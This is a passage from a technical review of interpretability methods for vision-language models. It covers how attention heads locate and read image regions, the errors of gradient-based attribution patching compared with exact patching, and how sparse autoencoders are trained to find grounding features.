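The idea that a model first finds a location and then reads what is there comes from earlier work by Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), *Visual symbolic mechanisms*. They showed Qwen2-VL-7B two coloured shapes with a caption that described one and stopped just before describing the other. They built two kinds of input pair, each of which should affect only one type of head.

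In one kind, the source image had the two objects in swapped positions. The object still to be described was the same, so patching a head that carries its colour would have no effect, while patching one that carries its position would make the model name the wrong object. The heads with this second effect, called position ID heads, were mostly in layers 18 to 21. In the other kind, a new object replaced the one still to be described, in the same position. Only heads that carry the object's features should then matter, and these feature retrieval heads were mostly in layers 21 to 27.

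The feature retrieval heads correspond closely to gaze heads. The position ID heads look more like relay heads than binding heads, because at the last token they attend mainly to the words describing the previous object. Assouel and colleagues also found signs of an earlier stage that would be the binding step, in which the caption's words pick up the positions of the objects they describe.

To test the role of position, they averaged the difference between the image keys at two locations, then added it to the keys at one location and subtracted it from those at the other to swap their position codes. Doing this in layers 21 to 28 made the model report the other object's colour with 93 to 99% effectiveness.

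They then linked position codes to errors. On 4 × 4 grids, accuracy was 79% when the objects were distinctive and 59% when they shared colours and shapes. Replacing the last token's vector at layer 18 with an average from the distinctive grids raised accuracy on the shared-feature grids to 70%. They conclude that weak position codes are a key cause of the errors. But they took each average from trials with the same target position, so the patch also contained information about where the answer was. That information could raise accuracy even if the original errors had a different cause.

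In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) examined where the position codes come from. They first reproduced the same order, position before colour, in Qwen2-VL-7B with three coloured squares. Patching the last token transferred the position in layers 20 to 22 and the colour from layer 23. They then trained linear probes on the image tokens leaving the projector. The probes identified almost perfectly which of the three places an object was in, and gave matching answers for background tokens in a strip around each object. They conclude that the vision encoder is the main source of spatial information and that the language model adds to it.

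This seems to conflict with Schaumlöffel and colleagues, who conclude that the language model reconstructs positions itself. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, they could recover little about a token's position with probes just after the projector, except at the image's corners, but much more by about layer 12. However, the two studies used different encoders and different tasks, and telling left from middle from right is far easier than finding a token's exact row and column in a 24 × 24 grid. An encoder could easily preserve the rough layout but lose the exact coordinates, and that loss would matter more for writing boxes than for reading panels.

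### Heads chosen by patching and heads chosen by attention

Gandikota and colleagues compared their 32 gaze heads with the 100 that Gandikota and Bau had chosen using attention scores on comic strips. They also recalculated the attention-based gaze score on the new panel task so the comparison wouldn't depend on the type of image.

| Heads | Query patch moves the location (%) | Value patch moves the letter (%) |
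|---|---|---|
| 32 chosen by patching | 74.0 | 93.7 |
| Top 32 by attention, same task | 63.3 | 64.8 |
| Top 100 by attention, same task | 65.3 | 93.4 |
| Top 100 by attention, comics | 64.2 | 50.0 |
| Random heads | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The 32 heads have an advantage on the query patch partly because the researchers used that patch to choose them. The value patch is a fairer test, and matching their performance on it takes about three times as many heads chosen by attention. Attention is still a reasonable way to find heads that read the image, since 23 of the 32 are among the 100 it identified using the comics.

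The gaze score is a poor way to find the rest of the circuit. The 100 heads from the comics include 4 of the 16 relay heads and none of the 16 language heads, while a random selection would include about 1.4 of each. They also include only 3 of the 18 binding heads. Binding heads attend to the image from the shape word, but the gaze score measures attention only from the last prompt token.

Attention to the right panel didn't guarantee a correct answer here either. In an early version with all 26 letters, most of the model's wrong answers were letters that appeared nowhere in the image, often because it had misread a similar letter, such as Q as O. The published gaze heads were attending to the right panel in 97.6% of these errors.

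### Photographs and other models

When the researchers drew the shapes and letters over COCO photographs, patching the same binding heads moved the location in 96.7% of cases. The question's wording mattered more. When two sentences followed the shape word, patching the binding heads at that word worked in only 52.0% of cases. Patching them at the later words of the question as well raised this to 87.0%, so patching only at the shape word would underestimate the heads' effect.

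Ordinary questions about photographs, such as "What animals are in this image?", give weaker evidence that the model stores its progress as a place in the image. When the comma after the first name couldn't attend to that name, the model repeated it in 79.6% of lists, which shows only that the model depends on what it has already written. The gaze heads did attend more to the next object than to the previous one in 83.6% of lists.

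The researchers couldn't find the layers where the model chooses the next object in a photograph, because hiding that object's tokens from the text left 70% of lists unchanged. Much as Cui's probes suggest, the encoder spreads information about an object well beyond its outline, which the borders between panels had prevented. The model also doesn't list the objects from left to right. The larger of two objects came first in 70.8% of pairs and the left one in 53.1%, so a cursor moving along a row can't be the whole explanation.

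Other sizes of Qwen3-VL, from 2 to 32 billion parameters, also have binding, relay and gaze heads, though each model needs its own search to find them. Moving the cursor with the binding heads worked in 84.2% of cases in the 8-billion-parameter model but in only 10.5 to 23.5% in the other three.

For five models from other families, the researchers patched whole residual vectors and didn't search for heads. The table shows the best layer for each test, with Qwen3-VL for comparison. Two of the models couldn't do the list task.

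| Model | Location at the colon (%) | Location at the shape word (%) | Cursor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80.0 | 42.5 | 99 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 84.0 | 69.5 | not tested |
| InternVL3-8B | 65.5 | 68.0 | 94 |
| Pixtral-12B | 68.0 | 79.0 | 89 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 30.5 | 32.0 | 86 |
| Idefics3-8B | 38.5 | 31.0 | not tested |

Gandikota and colleagues conclude that all six models work out the location at the shape word, but their tests don't establish this for Gemma 3 and Idefics3. The patching results for these two models are close to the 25% expected from choosing a panel at random. The researchers also point out that every model loses 69 to 80% of its answers when later tokens can't attend to the shape word. But a model without access to the shape's name would have to guess among four panels, so it would lose about 75% of its answers wherever it normally works out the location.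 Gemma 3 may work out the location at several tokens together or only at the colon, and these tests don't distinguish between the two.

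## Gradient-based attribution and its errors

Patching all 1,024 heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B one at a time on 50 image pairs takes 51,200 runs. Patching each head separately at each of the 576 image tokens would take nearly 590,000 runs for a single pair. Gradients are the usual way to narrow the search because they can estimate the patching effects of all components at once. These estimates can be badly wrong, though often in predictable ways.

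### Attribution patching

The gradient of the logit difference with respect to a head's output tells the experimenter how much a small change in that output would matter. Attribution patching assumes that the effect stays proportional for a large change. Let $M(a)$ be the logit difference when the head outputs $a$ and the rest of the model runs as usual on the clean photograph. The first-order Taylor expansion around the clean activation gives

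$$M(a_{\text{corrupt}}) - M(a_{\text{clean}}) \approx (a_{\text{corrupt}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \nabla_a M(a_{\text{clean}})$$

Suppose a head outputs (3, 1) for the photograph with the cat and (1, 2) for the one without it, and the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the head's output is (0.5, −0.2). Replacing the first output with the second changes it by (−2, 1), so the estimated change in the logit difference is (−2 × 0.5) + (1 × −0.2) = −1.2.

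One backward pass computes the gradient for every activation in the model, so the whole calculation takes two forward passes, one per photograph, and one backward pass. To estimate the effect of restoring a component, the experimenter uses the gradient from the corrupted run and subtracts the corrupted activation from the clean one.

Attribution patching works only if the measure has a nonzero gradient in the clean run. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that this rules out KL divergence, a common measure of how far the patched model's output distribution is from the clean one. KL divergence is at its minimum of zero in the clean run, so its gradient there is zero and every component scores zero.

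### Tokens, components and edges

The same formula can score several kinds of unit. Scoring image tokens produces a heatmap of the parts of the image that affect the answer, but doesn't show where in the network the model uses them. Scoring attention heads and MLP layers ranks the components that might belong to a circuit. The formula can also score a sparse autoencoder's features by multiplying the change in each feature's activation by the gradient along that feature's direction.

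Syed and colleagues apply attribution patching to edges, the connections between components. An edge's score is the change in the earlier component's output multiplied by the gradient at the later component's input. That input is a sum of earlier outputs, so the same gradient applies to every edge leading into it. Gemma-2-2B has more than 79,000 edges by one count, and a single backward pass gives the gradients needed to score them all.

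Syed and colleagues ranked edges this way and checked whether the top ones belonged to circuits that people had already worked out by hand in small text models. In two of three tasks, the ranking did better than a search based on actual patching. Yet in the task where they compared the estimates with true patching effects, the match was weak ($R^2$ = 0.27), and the estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. Inaccurate estimates can still recover a circuit because its edges only need to score higher than the others. The researchers note that the hand-made circuits are also imperfect, so matching them doesn't prove a ranking correct. They recommend using gradients to discard most edges, then patching the rest.

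### Saturation

The simplest failure occurs when a component's activation is larger than it needs to be to produce its full effect. Suppose the output is min(a, 1), which rises with a up to 1 and then has zero gradient. The activation a is 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, so patching in the corrupted value changes the output from 1 to 0, a true effect of size 1.

At the clean point the curve is flat, so the gradient and the estimate are both 0, and the component's effect is missed completely. At the corrupted point the gradient is 1, so the estimate is 3 × 1 = 3, which is three times the actual effect.

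Integrated gradients averages the gradient at points along the path between the two activations. Here the gradient is 1 for a third of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1/3 and the estimate is 3 × 1/3 = 1. With enough points, the estimate is exact if only the component under test moves along the path. But each component then needs its own passes, which removes the advantage over patching.

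Nikankin and colleagues use a cheaper version for vision-language models. They move the whole input from the counterfactual prompt's embeddings $e'$ to the original prompt's embeddings $e$, and collect every component's gradient at each step:

$$\left|\,(a' - a)\cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_a M\Big(e' + \tfrac{i}{k}(e - e')\Big)\right|$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are the component's activations for the two prompts, and $k$ is 5. They scored heads and MLP neurons separately at each position in Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. On average, keeping the top 15% of components was enough to preserve at least 80% of the models' performance on image tasks, so the ranking finds components that matter. For text versions of the same tasks, 7% was enough.

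Five steps are quite coarse. In the saturation example, if a increases in equal steps, the five points are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. Only the first is on the slope, so the estimate is 3 × 1/5 = 0.6.

Moving the whole input also changes what the method estimates. Suppose a is the sum of two heads that each contribute 1.5. Patching either head leaves a at 1.5 and the output at 1, so neither has an effect alone. When both shrink together, the gradient is again 1 for a third of the path, and each head gets a score of 1.5 × 1/3 = 0.5. This score is wrong as an estimate of single-head patching, where the correct answer is 0, but it is more useful than 0 as a hint that the two heads back each other up.

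### Softmax, normalization and cancellation

Gradient-based attribution can underestimate a patch's effect on the attention softmax, because a head that already puts nearly all its attention on one token barely responds to small changes in its scores. For example, if a head attends to two tokens and the cat token's score is 4.6 higher than the other's, the cat token gets a weight of 0.99. A patch that reverses the difference lowers this weight to 0.01, a change of −0.98, but the gradient predicts a change of only −0.09. This error arises when a patch changes where a later head attends. The relay heads in Qwen3-VL direct the gaze heads in this way.

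**Normalization layers** rescale the residual vector to a standard size before each attention or MLP layer. Doubling the vector doesn't change the result, so the gradient through the normalization layer has no component along the vector. If the comparison activation is all zeros, the scores of the vector's parts therefore add up to zero, even though the vector fully determines the normalization layer's output.

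**Cancelling effects** can turn a small percentage error in one path into a large one in the total. Suppose a head raises the logit difference by 5 through one path and lowers it by 4.8 through another, for a true effect of 0.2. Overestimating the first path's effect by 10% gives a total of 0.7, which is 3.5 times the true effect.

Effects can cancel across examples too. If a head adds 2 to the logit difference in half the photographs and subtracts 2 in the other half, its average effect is zero. Nikankin and colleagues avoid this by taking the absolute value of each effect before averaging. But random errors then no longer average out, so a head with noisy gradients can rank too high.

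Even when scores don't cancel, their average may describe no single example well. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) divided addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each operand and ranked Gemma-2-2B's edges for each type. No two rankings were identical, though they formed about five families. Edge rankings might also differ between photographs of large and small objects, so it is worth scoring the two groups separately before combining the scores.

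The estimates also depend on the choice of image pair. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by dropping the corrupted input. They look for gradient directions shared by paraphrases of a prompt and rank components by their contribution to those directions. In GPT-2 small, the ten top-ranked heads all belonged to a known circuit, but the paper tests the method only on small text models.

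### The baseline image and the look of a heatmap

Attributing a model's answer to parts of an image requires a baseline image that represents missing information. The formula multiplies the gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline, so any part that matches the baseline scores zero. With an all-black baseline, a black cat's pixels score about zero even if the answer depends entirely on them. Using the same photograph with the cat erased as the baseline avoids this, but most of the differences are then on the cat, so the attribution map looks well grounded partly because of the choice of baseline.

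A convincing heatmap can also come from a method that doesn't depend on what the model learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed this for image classifiers by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the output layer, and comparing the heatmaps before and after. Guided backpropagation still produced much the same map, so the map couldn't explain what the network had learned. Plain gradient maps changed, as did maps made by multiplying the gradient by the input, but the latter still showed the outlines of objects because those come from the input itself.

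The same check works on a vision-language model. If a heatmap still highlights the cat after someone randomizes the language model's weights, it can't be evidence of how the language model grounds the word "cat".

### Adding a second-order correction

Attribution patching follows a straight line, so a natural improvement is to include the curvature. With $\delta = a_{\text{corrupt}} - a_{\text{clean}}$ and $H$ as the matrix of second derivatives, the true effect is

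$$M(a_{\text{clean}} + \delta) - M(a_{\text{clean}}) = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) finds that the curvature term is usually the largest part of the error, and that the curvature comes mainly from how the later layers respond. For MLP neurons, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimate with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%.

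The experimenter can compute the correction without the full matrix $H$ by multiplying the gradient by $\delta$ and differentiating the result. A multi-step version divides the patch into $K$ smaller steps and corrects each one, which reduces the bound on the remaining error by a factor of $K^2$.

The table shows the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, the model has to identify which of two people received something. In the fact task, it completes factual sentences.

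| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too slow |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too slow |

In Pythia-410M, the one-step correction more than doubles the error because the patch is so large that a quadratic curve fits worse than a straight line.

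The errors on facts stay high with every method. This is unexpected because Zhang and Wang give each head its own path for integrated gradients, so with enough steps the result should equal the patching effect. Ten steps may be too few, although five-step correction and integrated gradients agree to within 0.1 points on Gemma, and the two methods are unlikely to make the same numerical error. Some of the remaining gap may exist because the gradient runs and the patching runs measure different things.

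The correction can identify a head that attribution patching would miss. One head in GPT-2, already known to detect repeated names, ranks 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. After correction, it ranks 12th.

Compute time is a bigger problem than the paper suggests. By Zhang and Wang's count, the one-step correction takes two backward passes per head for each prompt, whereas patching the head exactly takes one forward pass. The correction is therefore slower than exact patching unless its computation can be shared across many heads.

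They also propose a reliability score, the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the original estimate, to flag the heads that need correcting. In Pythia-410M, flagging scores above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, although only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much. But calculating the score requires the curvature term, so flagging saves computation only if it is used to choose which heads get the multi-step version.

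### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the low cost of attribution patching and replace the gradient. They use coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that passes the output's score backwards and divides it among the inputs of each layer. The rules for a transformer target several of the errors above:

- In an attention head, treat the attention weights as constants.
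- In a normalization layer, treat the divisor as a constant.
- In an activation function, use the ratio of output to input instead of the slope.
- Where two values multiply each other, give half the credit to each.

For min(a, 1) at a = 3, the ratio is 1/3. The estimate is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is correct because the corrupted value is zero. If the corrupted value were 1.5, the estimate would be (3 − 1.5) × 1/3 = 0.5, but the true effect would be zero because the output would stay at 1.

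The researchers compared both methods with true patching in eight text models, using 100 prompt pairs from the name task. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with true patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. Relevance patching improved on attribution patching most for MLP outputs and the residual stream. A high correlation shows that the estimates are roughly proportional to the true effects, but they could still all be too large or too small.

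Treating attention weights as constants could be a serious drawback for grounding, because it ignores any effect a head has by changing where later heads attend. Relevance patching would therefore probably give low scores to the binding and relay heads in Qwen3-VL and high scores to the gaze heads.

The next table compares the methods for one image pair and $N$ components. The last column gives each method's estimate for the saturation example. Gradients are taken at the clean point, except for integrated gradients, where they are taken along the path.

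| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Estimate (true effect 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | N + 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Attribution patching | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients over the input, five steps | 6 | 5 | 0.6 |
| One-step curvature correction | about N | about 2N | 0 |
| Relevance patching | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The curvature correction does nothing in this example because a flat line has no curvature. The theory behind it assumes that the output changes smoothly, but min(a, 1) has a sharp corner at a = 1.

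### Do gradients find the image tokens that matter for grounding?

To test this, Schaumlöffel and colleagues used integrated gradients to rank image tokens by their effect on the correct class name or box coordinates, then replaced the top-ranked tokens with the average token. The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's success rates.

| Tokens replaced | Share of image tokens (%) | Writing boxes (%) | Naming objects (%) |
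|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 35.34 | 58.10 |
| Random | 8 | 35.09 | 56.58 |
| Object without its outer ring | 3 | 31.73 | 55.29 |
| Whole object | 8 | 5.92 | 19.44 |
| Highest integrated gradients | 4 | 22.14 | 48.40 |
| Highest integrated gradients | 8 | 15.84 | 43.95 |
| Highest integrated gradients | 16 | 8.75 | 37.28 |
| Highest integrated gradients | 32 | 2.79 | 29.05 |
| Highest integrated gradients | 48 | 0.86 | 32.25 |

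The ranking is much better than chance, but replacing the top 8% of tokens does less damage than replacing the object's own tokens, especially to naming. The model names the object more often when nearly half of all image tokens are replaced than when only the 8% covering the object are.

One explanation is that the gradients are inaccurate for any of the reasons above. The paper doesn't give the baseline or the number of steps, so it is hard to judge how much either saturation or a poor baseline contributes.

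Redundancy could produce the same gap even if every score were right, because the method scores tokens individually but the experiment removes them together. If the top 46 tokens (8% of 576) include only half of the cat, the model may still be able to name it from the other half, which it can't do when the whole object is removed. This would explain why removing the top tokens harms naming less than box-writing, since a model can recognize a cat from its head but needs its full extent to draw the box.

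The ranking also uses the size of each score and ignores its sign, so some top-ranked tokens may count against the right answer. Removing those tokens would help, which could be why naming improves slightly between 32% and 48%, though the change may also be noise.

The comparison isn't quite equal, either. The object covers 8% of the tokens on average, but more in some photographs and less in others, while the gradient method apparently removes a fixed 8% from each. For a large object, the gradient method then removes far fewer tokens than the object mask does. When the researchers repeated the test on Pascal VOC, they matched the number of tokens, and the gap in box-writing nearly disappeared in two of the three models:

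| Writing boxes on Pascal VOC (%) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InternVL-3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None replaced | 52.41 | 63.68 | 85.78 |
| Whole object | 9.52 | 18.63 | 26.35 |
| Highest integrated gradients | 22.63 | 20.83 | 27.00 |
| Random | 50.41 | 61.08 | 83.76 |

The gap in naming is still large. InternVL-3.5 names 52.94% of the objects after their tokens are removed and 89.34% after the same number of top-ranked tokens are removed, which fits the redundancy explanation.

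When few tokens are replaced, choosing them by gradient ranking reduces box-writing more than choosing them from the object mask. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, replacing the top 4% of tokens reduces box-writing by 13 points, while replacing the 3% in the object's interior reduces it by less than 4. In InternVL-3.5, the reductions are 29 points for the top 4% and 0.3 points for a similar share from the interior. The top-ranked tokens may lie on the object's edges, which a box depends on most, or outside the object, in places the model uses to determine the image's layout. Counting the top-ranked tokens in each area and removing each group separately would help decide between these explanations.

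A token outside the object is therefore not necessarily a mistake in the heatmap.

### Ranking by gradient, then patching

The practical answer is to use gradients to choose what to patch, and to patch enough of the rest to learn how far the ranking can be trusted. For the 1,024 heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the procedure might be:

1. **Score every head.** Use logit difference or the log probability of the box's digits, and average over at least 10 to 15 image pairs. Run attribution patching from both the clean and the corrupted photograph. If the two estimates disagree, suspect saturation and use integrated gradients with more steps.
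2. **Patch the top 50 heads one at a time.** These measured effects replace the estimates.
3. **Patch a sample of 50 from the rest.** Divide the remaining heads into groups by estimated effect and draw equally from each, so that the sample includes heads with scores near zero.
4. **Compare the sample's estimates with its measured effects.** If a low-ranked head turns out to matter, patch more heads, starting with the layer where it was found.

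The sample has to come from the whole range of estimates. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patched 256 of the 14,336 MLP neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-9B. Some were the neurons with the largest estimates, and the rest were a sample drawn equally from eight groups. They then added the sample's median error to every estimate they hadn't checked. This reduced the average error by 17 to 26% compared with using the same computing time on the largest estimates alone. When they took the median error from the top-ranked neurons instead, the average error nearly doubled in two of the three tasks, because the errors of the top candidates aren't typical of the rest.

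Samples of 32 or 64 neurons gave most of the benefit. The correction adds the same amount to every unchecked estimate, though, so it can't pick out an important component that the gradient missed.

A small sample also can't reliably find a few missed heads. If 10 of the 974 heads outside the top 50 matter, a random sample of 50 has only about a 41% chance of including any of them. If none of the 50 sampled heads matters, the experimenter can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 6% of the 974 do, which could still be more than 50 heads. Patching whole layers except for the top heads is a better check for a large group of missed heads.

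Some heads will have a high integrated-gradients score but no effect when patched alone. They may be backups for one another, like the two heads in the saturation example, so it is worth patching them together before discarding them.

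## Training sparse autoencoders and picking out grounding features

Patching can show that a head matters, but the vector it copies may carry several properties of the cat at once, such as its category, colour and position. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network meant to separate these properties. It is trained on activations saved from the model and learns to reconstruct each one as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. If the superposition account is right, each direction should come closer than a neuron does to representing a single property.

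### Encoding and decoding one activation

The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of feature activations $f$, and the decoder turns that list into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ detects one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activation, called an L1 penalty:

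$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

Without the penalty, the network could use thousands of features for every activation, and none of them would need to mean anything.

Suppose $x$ is (2, 2) and the dictionary has three features: "cat" with direction (0.6, 0.8), "fabric" with (1, 0) and "metal" with (0, −1). For simplicity, the encoder's rows equal these directions, each feature has a bias of −1, and the decoder has no bias. "Cat" then gets 1.2 + 1.6 − 1 = 1.8, "fabric" gets 2 − 1 = 1, and "metal" gets −3, which the ReLU sets to 0. The decoder returns 1.8 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (1, 0) = (2.08, 1.44), with a squared error of 0.32. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.28 and the loss is 0.60.

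The penalty causes what *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) calls activation shrinkage. If a single feature has a true strength of $a$, the value of $f$ that minimizes $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$ is $a - \lambda/2$, so the SAE always underestimates the feature's strength. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* uses a λ of 0.04, which would lower an isolated feature by 0.02. Whether that is a lot depends on the scale of the activations.

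A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest feature activations. With $k = 1$, the SAE in the example keeps only "cat" and returns (1.08, 1.44), which raises the squared error to 1.16. Researchers often report this error as the fraction of variance unexplained. If the average activation is zero, this fraction is the squared error divided by the squared length of $x$, which is 8, so it is 4% with two features and 14.5% with one. BatchTopK requires $k$ active features only on average, so a detailed patch can use more of them than a blank wall. A Matryoshka SAE nests small dictionaries inside larger ones and trains each to reconstruct the activation by itself, which pushes the first features to be broad.

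### Where to attach the autoencoder

A dictionary can describe only the activations it was trained on, so the choice of layer and token position limits what it can reveal about grounding.

Features in the **vision encoder** describe what CLIP extracted from the image before the language model processed it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues trained most of their SAEs on CLIP's class token, a single vector for the whole image. The monosemanticity scores given earlier come from those SAEs. A class-token feature has one activation per image, so it can't show where in the image something is. For their experiments on LLaVA, Pach and colleagues trained another SAE on patch vectors, using two random patches from each ImageNet image.

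Image information first enters the language model's space at the projector's output. Cui and colleagues used probes to recover an object's rough location there, so a dictionary trained at this point might contain location features. The main studies have instead trained their dictionaries in the encoder or the language model.

Features at the image tokens inside the language model show how the model represents each part of the picture. When the image comes before the question, these features are the same for every question, so a "cat" feature can show that the model represents a cat at that position, but not that the question made the model select it.

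The depth of the layer matters too. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) set every image token in LLaVA-NeXT to zero at one layer at a time. At layers after 12, this hardly changed the coherence of the model's descriptions. They conclude that the text tokens have collected the image information by then. Coherence is a loose measure, since a model that had lost the image could still write a fluent description of something else. But adding a concept to the image tokens also had less effect at later layers, which supports their conclusion. A feature found at the image tokens in layer 24 may therefore describe information that the model no longer uses.

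Features at the text tokens can reflect which image content the question refers to. These features have no position in the image, so locating that content requires tracing them back through the attention heads.

### Training choices

The table compares the SAEs from three studies. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) examines LLaVA-MORE, which combines CLIP with the language model Llama 3.1 8B.

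| | Pach and colleagues | Rajaram and colleagues | Naghashyar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | CLIP, layer 22 | LLaVA-NeXT, layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 | LLaVA-MORE, all layers |
| Data | ImageNet | 1.2 million captioned images | 50,000 image questions |
| Features | 65,536 | about 32,000 per layer | over a million in total |
| Active per token | 20 | 5 on average | 50 |
| Starting point | random | random | SAEs trained on text |

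Images supply far more tokens than questions do. In Naghashyar's data, 28.4 million of the 31.6 million tokens come from images, so an SAE trained on all of them would use most of its dictionary for images. Rajaram and colleagues balanced the two kinds of token to get features for both.

Researchers give **dictionary size** as an expansion factor, the number of features divided by the length of the activation. Pach and colleagues found that the best feature scores higher as the dictionary grows, up to an expansion factor of 64. Across the whole dictionary, scores improve only up to a factor of 4, and the largest dictionaries do worse overall than one with no expansion, though they still contain a larger number of good features. Larger dictionaries also tend to split one feature into several.

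**Number of active features.** Using fewer active features makes the result easier to interpret but loses more of the activation. In separate SAEs trained by Pach and colleagues, one active feature explained 31.3% of the variance, 20 explained 66.8% and 50 explained 74.9%.

Even five features per token may be enough for images. When Rajaram and colleagues replaced the image tokens with SAE reconstructions, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy on three question-answering benchmarks fell only slightly. This is a weak test at later layers, where the model hardly uses the image tokens. When they replaced the text tokens as well, accuracy dropped to near chance and the model's answers became incoherent. They suggest that training on captions didn't prepare the SAE for multiple-choice questions. Five features may also be too few for a text token that has to represent both the question and the partly finished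 answer.

**Starting from a text SAE.** Training an SAE from scratch takes a lot of data, and published SAEs already exist for many language models. Naghashyar and colleagues started from Llama Scope, a set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, and continued training on LLaVA-MORE's activations. This left 3.2% of the variance unexplained on average, compared with 5.0% when training started from random weights. Each feature also keeps its number, so researchers can compare the same feature before and after the continued training.

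An SAE trained on the text tokens alone left only 0.5% of the variance unexplained, compared with 3.7% for one trained on image tokens alone. The 0.5% figure may make the SAE look better than it is. If the text tokens include the start marker, its extreme, constant values could make up most of the variance, and they are easy to reconstruct.

A text SAE can also serve as a measuring instrument without any further training. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, connected CLIP to Gemma-2-2B and trained only a linear projector between them. The language model stayed exactly as it was, so its existing SAEs still fitted it. They ran these SAEs on the 256 image tokens at each layer and measured three things:

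- **Reconstruction error**, over 5,000 examples.
- **The share of features active**, over the same examples.
- **Whether the features' descriptions fit the image.** For 1,000 images, they took the three most active features over all the image tokens, leaving out very common ones, and asked GPT-4o whether any description strongly matched something in the picture.

The error and the share of active features fell, and the match with the image rose, until all three levelled off around layer 18 of 26. The researchers conclude that image information takes on the form of the model's language features only in the middle to late layers. Their model scored 39.6% on GQA, compared with 62.0% for LLaVA-1.5, so the simple projector might partly explain the delay. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that some language models don't show the delay, and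 that adding the text SAE's reconstruction error to the projector's training loss removes it in those that do.

Text features are a poor guide to image features, at least in the earlier layers of LLaVA-NeXT. Rajaram and colleagues tried to change what the model recognizes in an image by adding text-derived directions to its image tokens, but these worked no better than random vectors. *Same Concept, Different Directions* likewise finds that one concept can have different directions for images and text in a joint embedding space. A joint dictionary may therefore need two features for "cat", and a researcher who looks up only the one that fires on the word could miss the one that fires on the picture.

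### Choosing candidates

A dictionary has too many features to inspect by hand, so researchers narrow it down in one of four ways.

One way to pick out grounding features is to compare each feature's activation on an object with its activation on the background. In a photograph of a cat, a feature's score is its average activation on the cat's tokens minus its average on the rest of the image. A feature that averages 2.4 on the cat and 0.3 elsewhere scores 2.1. That feature could still be responding to fur or to the middle of the picture, so the comparison should cover many photographs and include copies with the cat erased. It also makes sense to leave the tokens right next to the cat out of the background average, because Neo and colleagues found information about the object there.

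This comparison works well for finding features that represent what an object is, but poorly for those that represent where it is. A feature for the left half of the image is active on both the cat and the pillow beside it, so its activations may largely cancel in the difference. Finding it requires comparing images of the same cat at each end of the bed.

The second way is to treat each feature as a classifier and score it on labelled examples. If a feature is active on 40 of 50 cat tokens and on 20 other tokens, two thirds of its detections are correct and it finds 80% of the cat tokens. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, is 0.73. The final score should come from examples that weren't used to choose the feature, because a feature can do well by luck. With 100 examples, half of them showing a cat, and 32,000 features that fire at random half the time, about one feature would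 classify at least 70 examples correctly.

*SAVE* (2025) selects features using a test of whether an object is present, then strengthens them while the model generates text. The share of descriptions that mention an object that isn't in the image fell by about 20 percentage points in Qwen2-VL and by 5 to 10 points in two LLaVA models.

A feature can be an excellent detector without affecting the answer. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) notes that SAEs learn whatever helps to reconstruct an activation, which may not be what the task requires. The third way to pick features is therefore to rank them by their effect on the output. Attribution patching estimates this effect quickly, with the errors described earlier, and removing the top features one at a time measures it directly.

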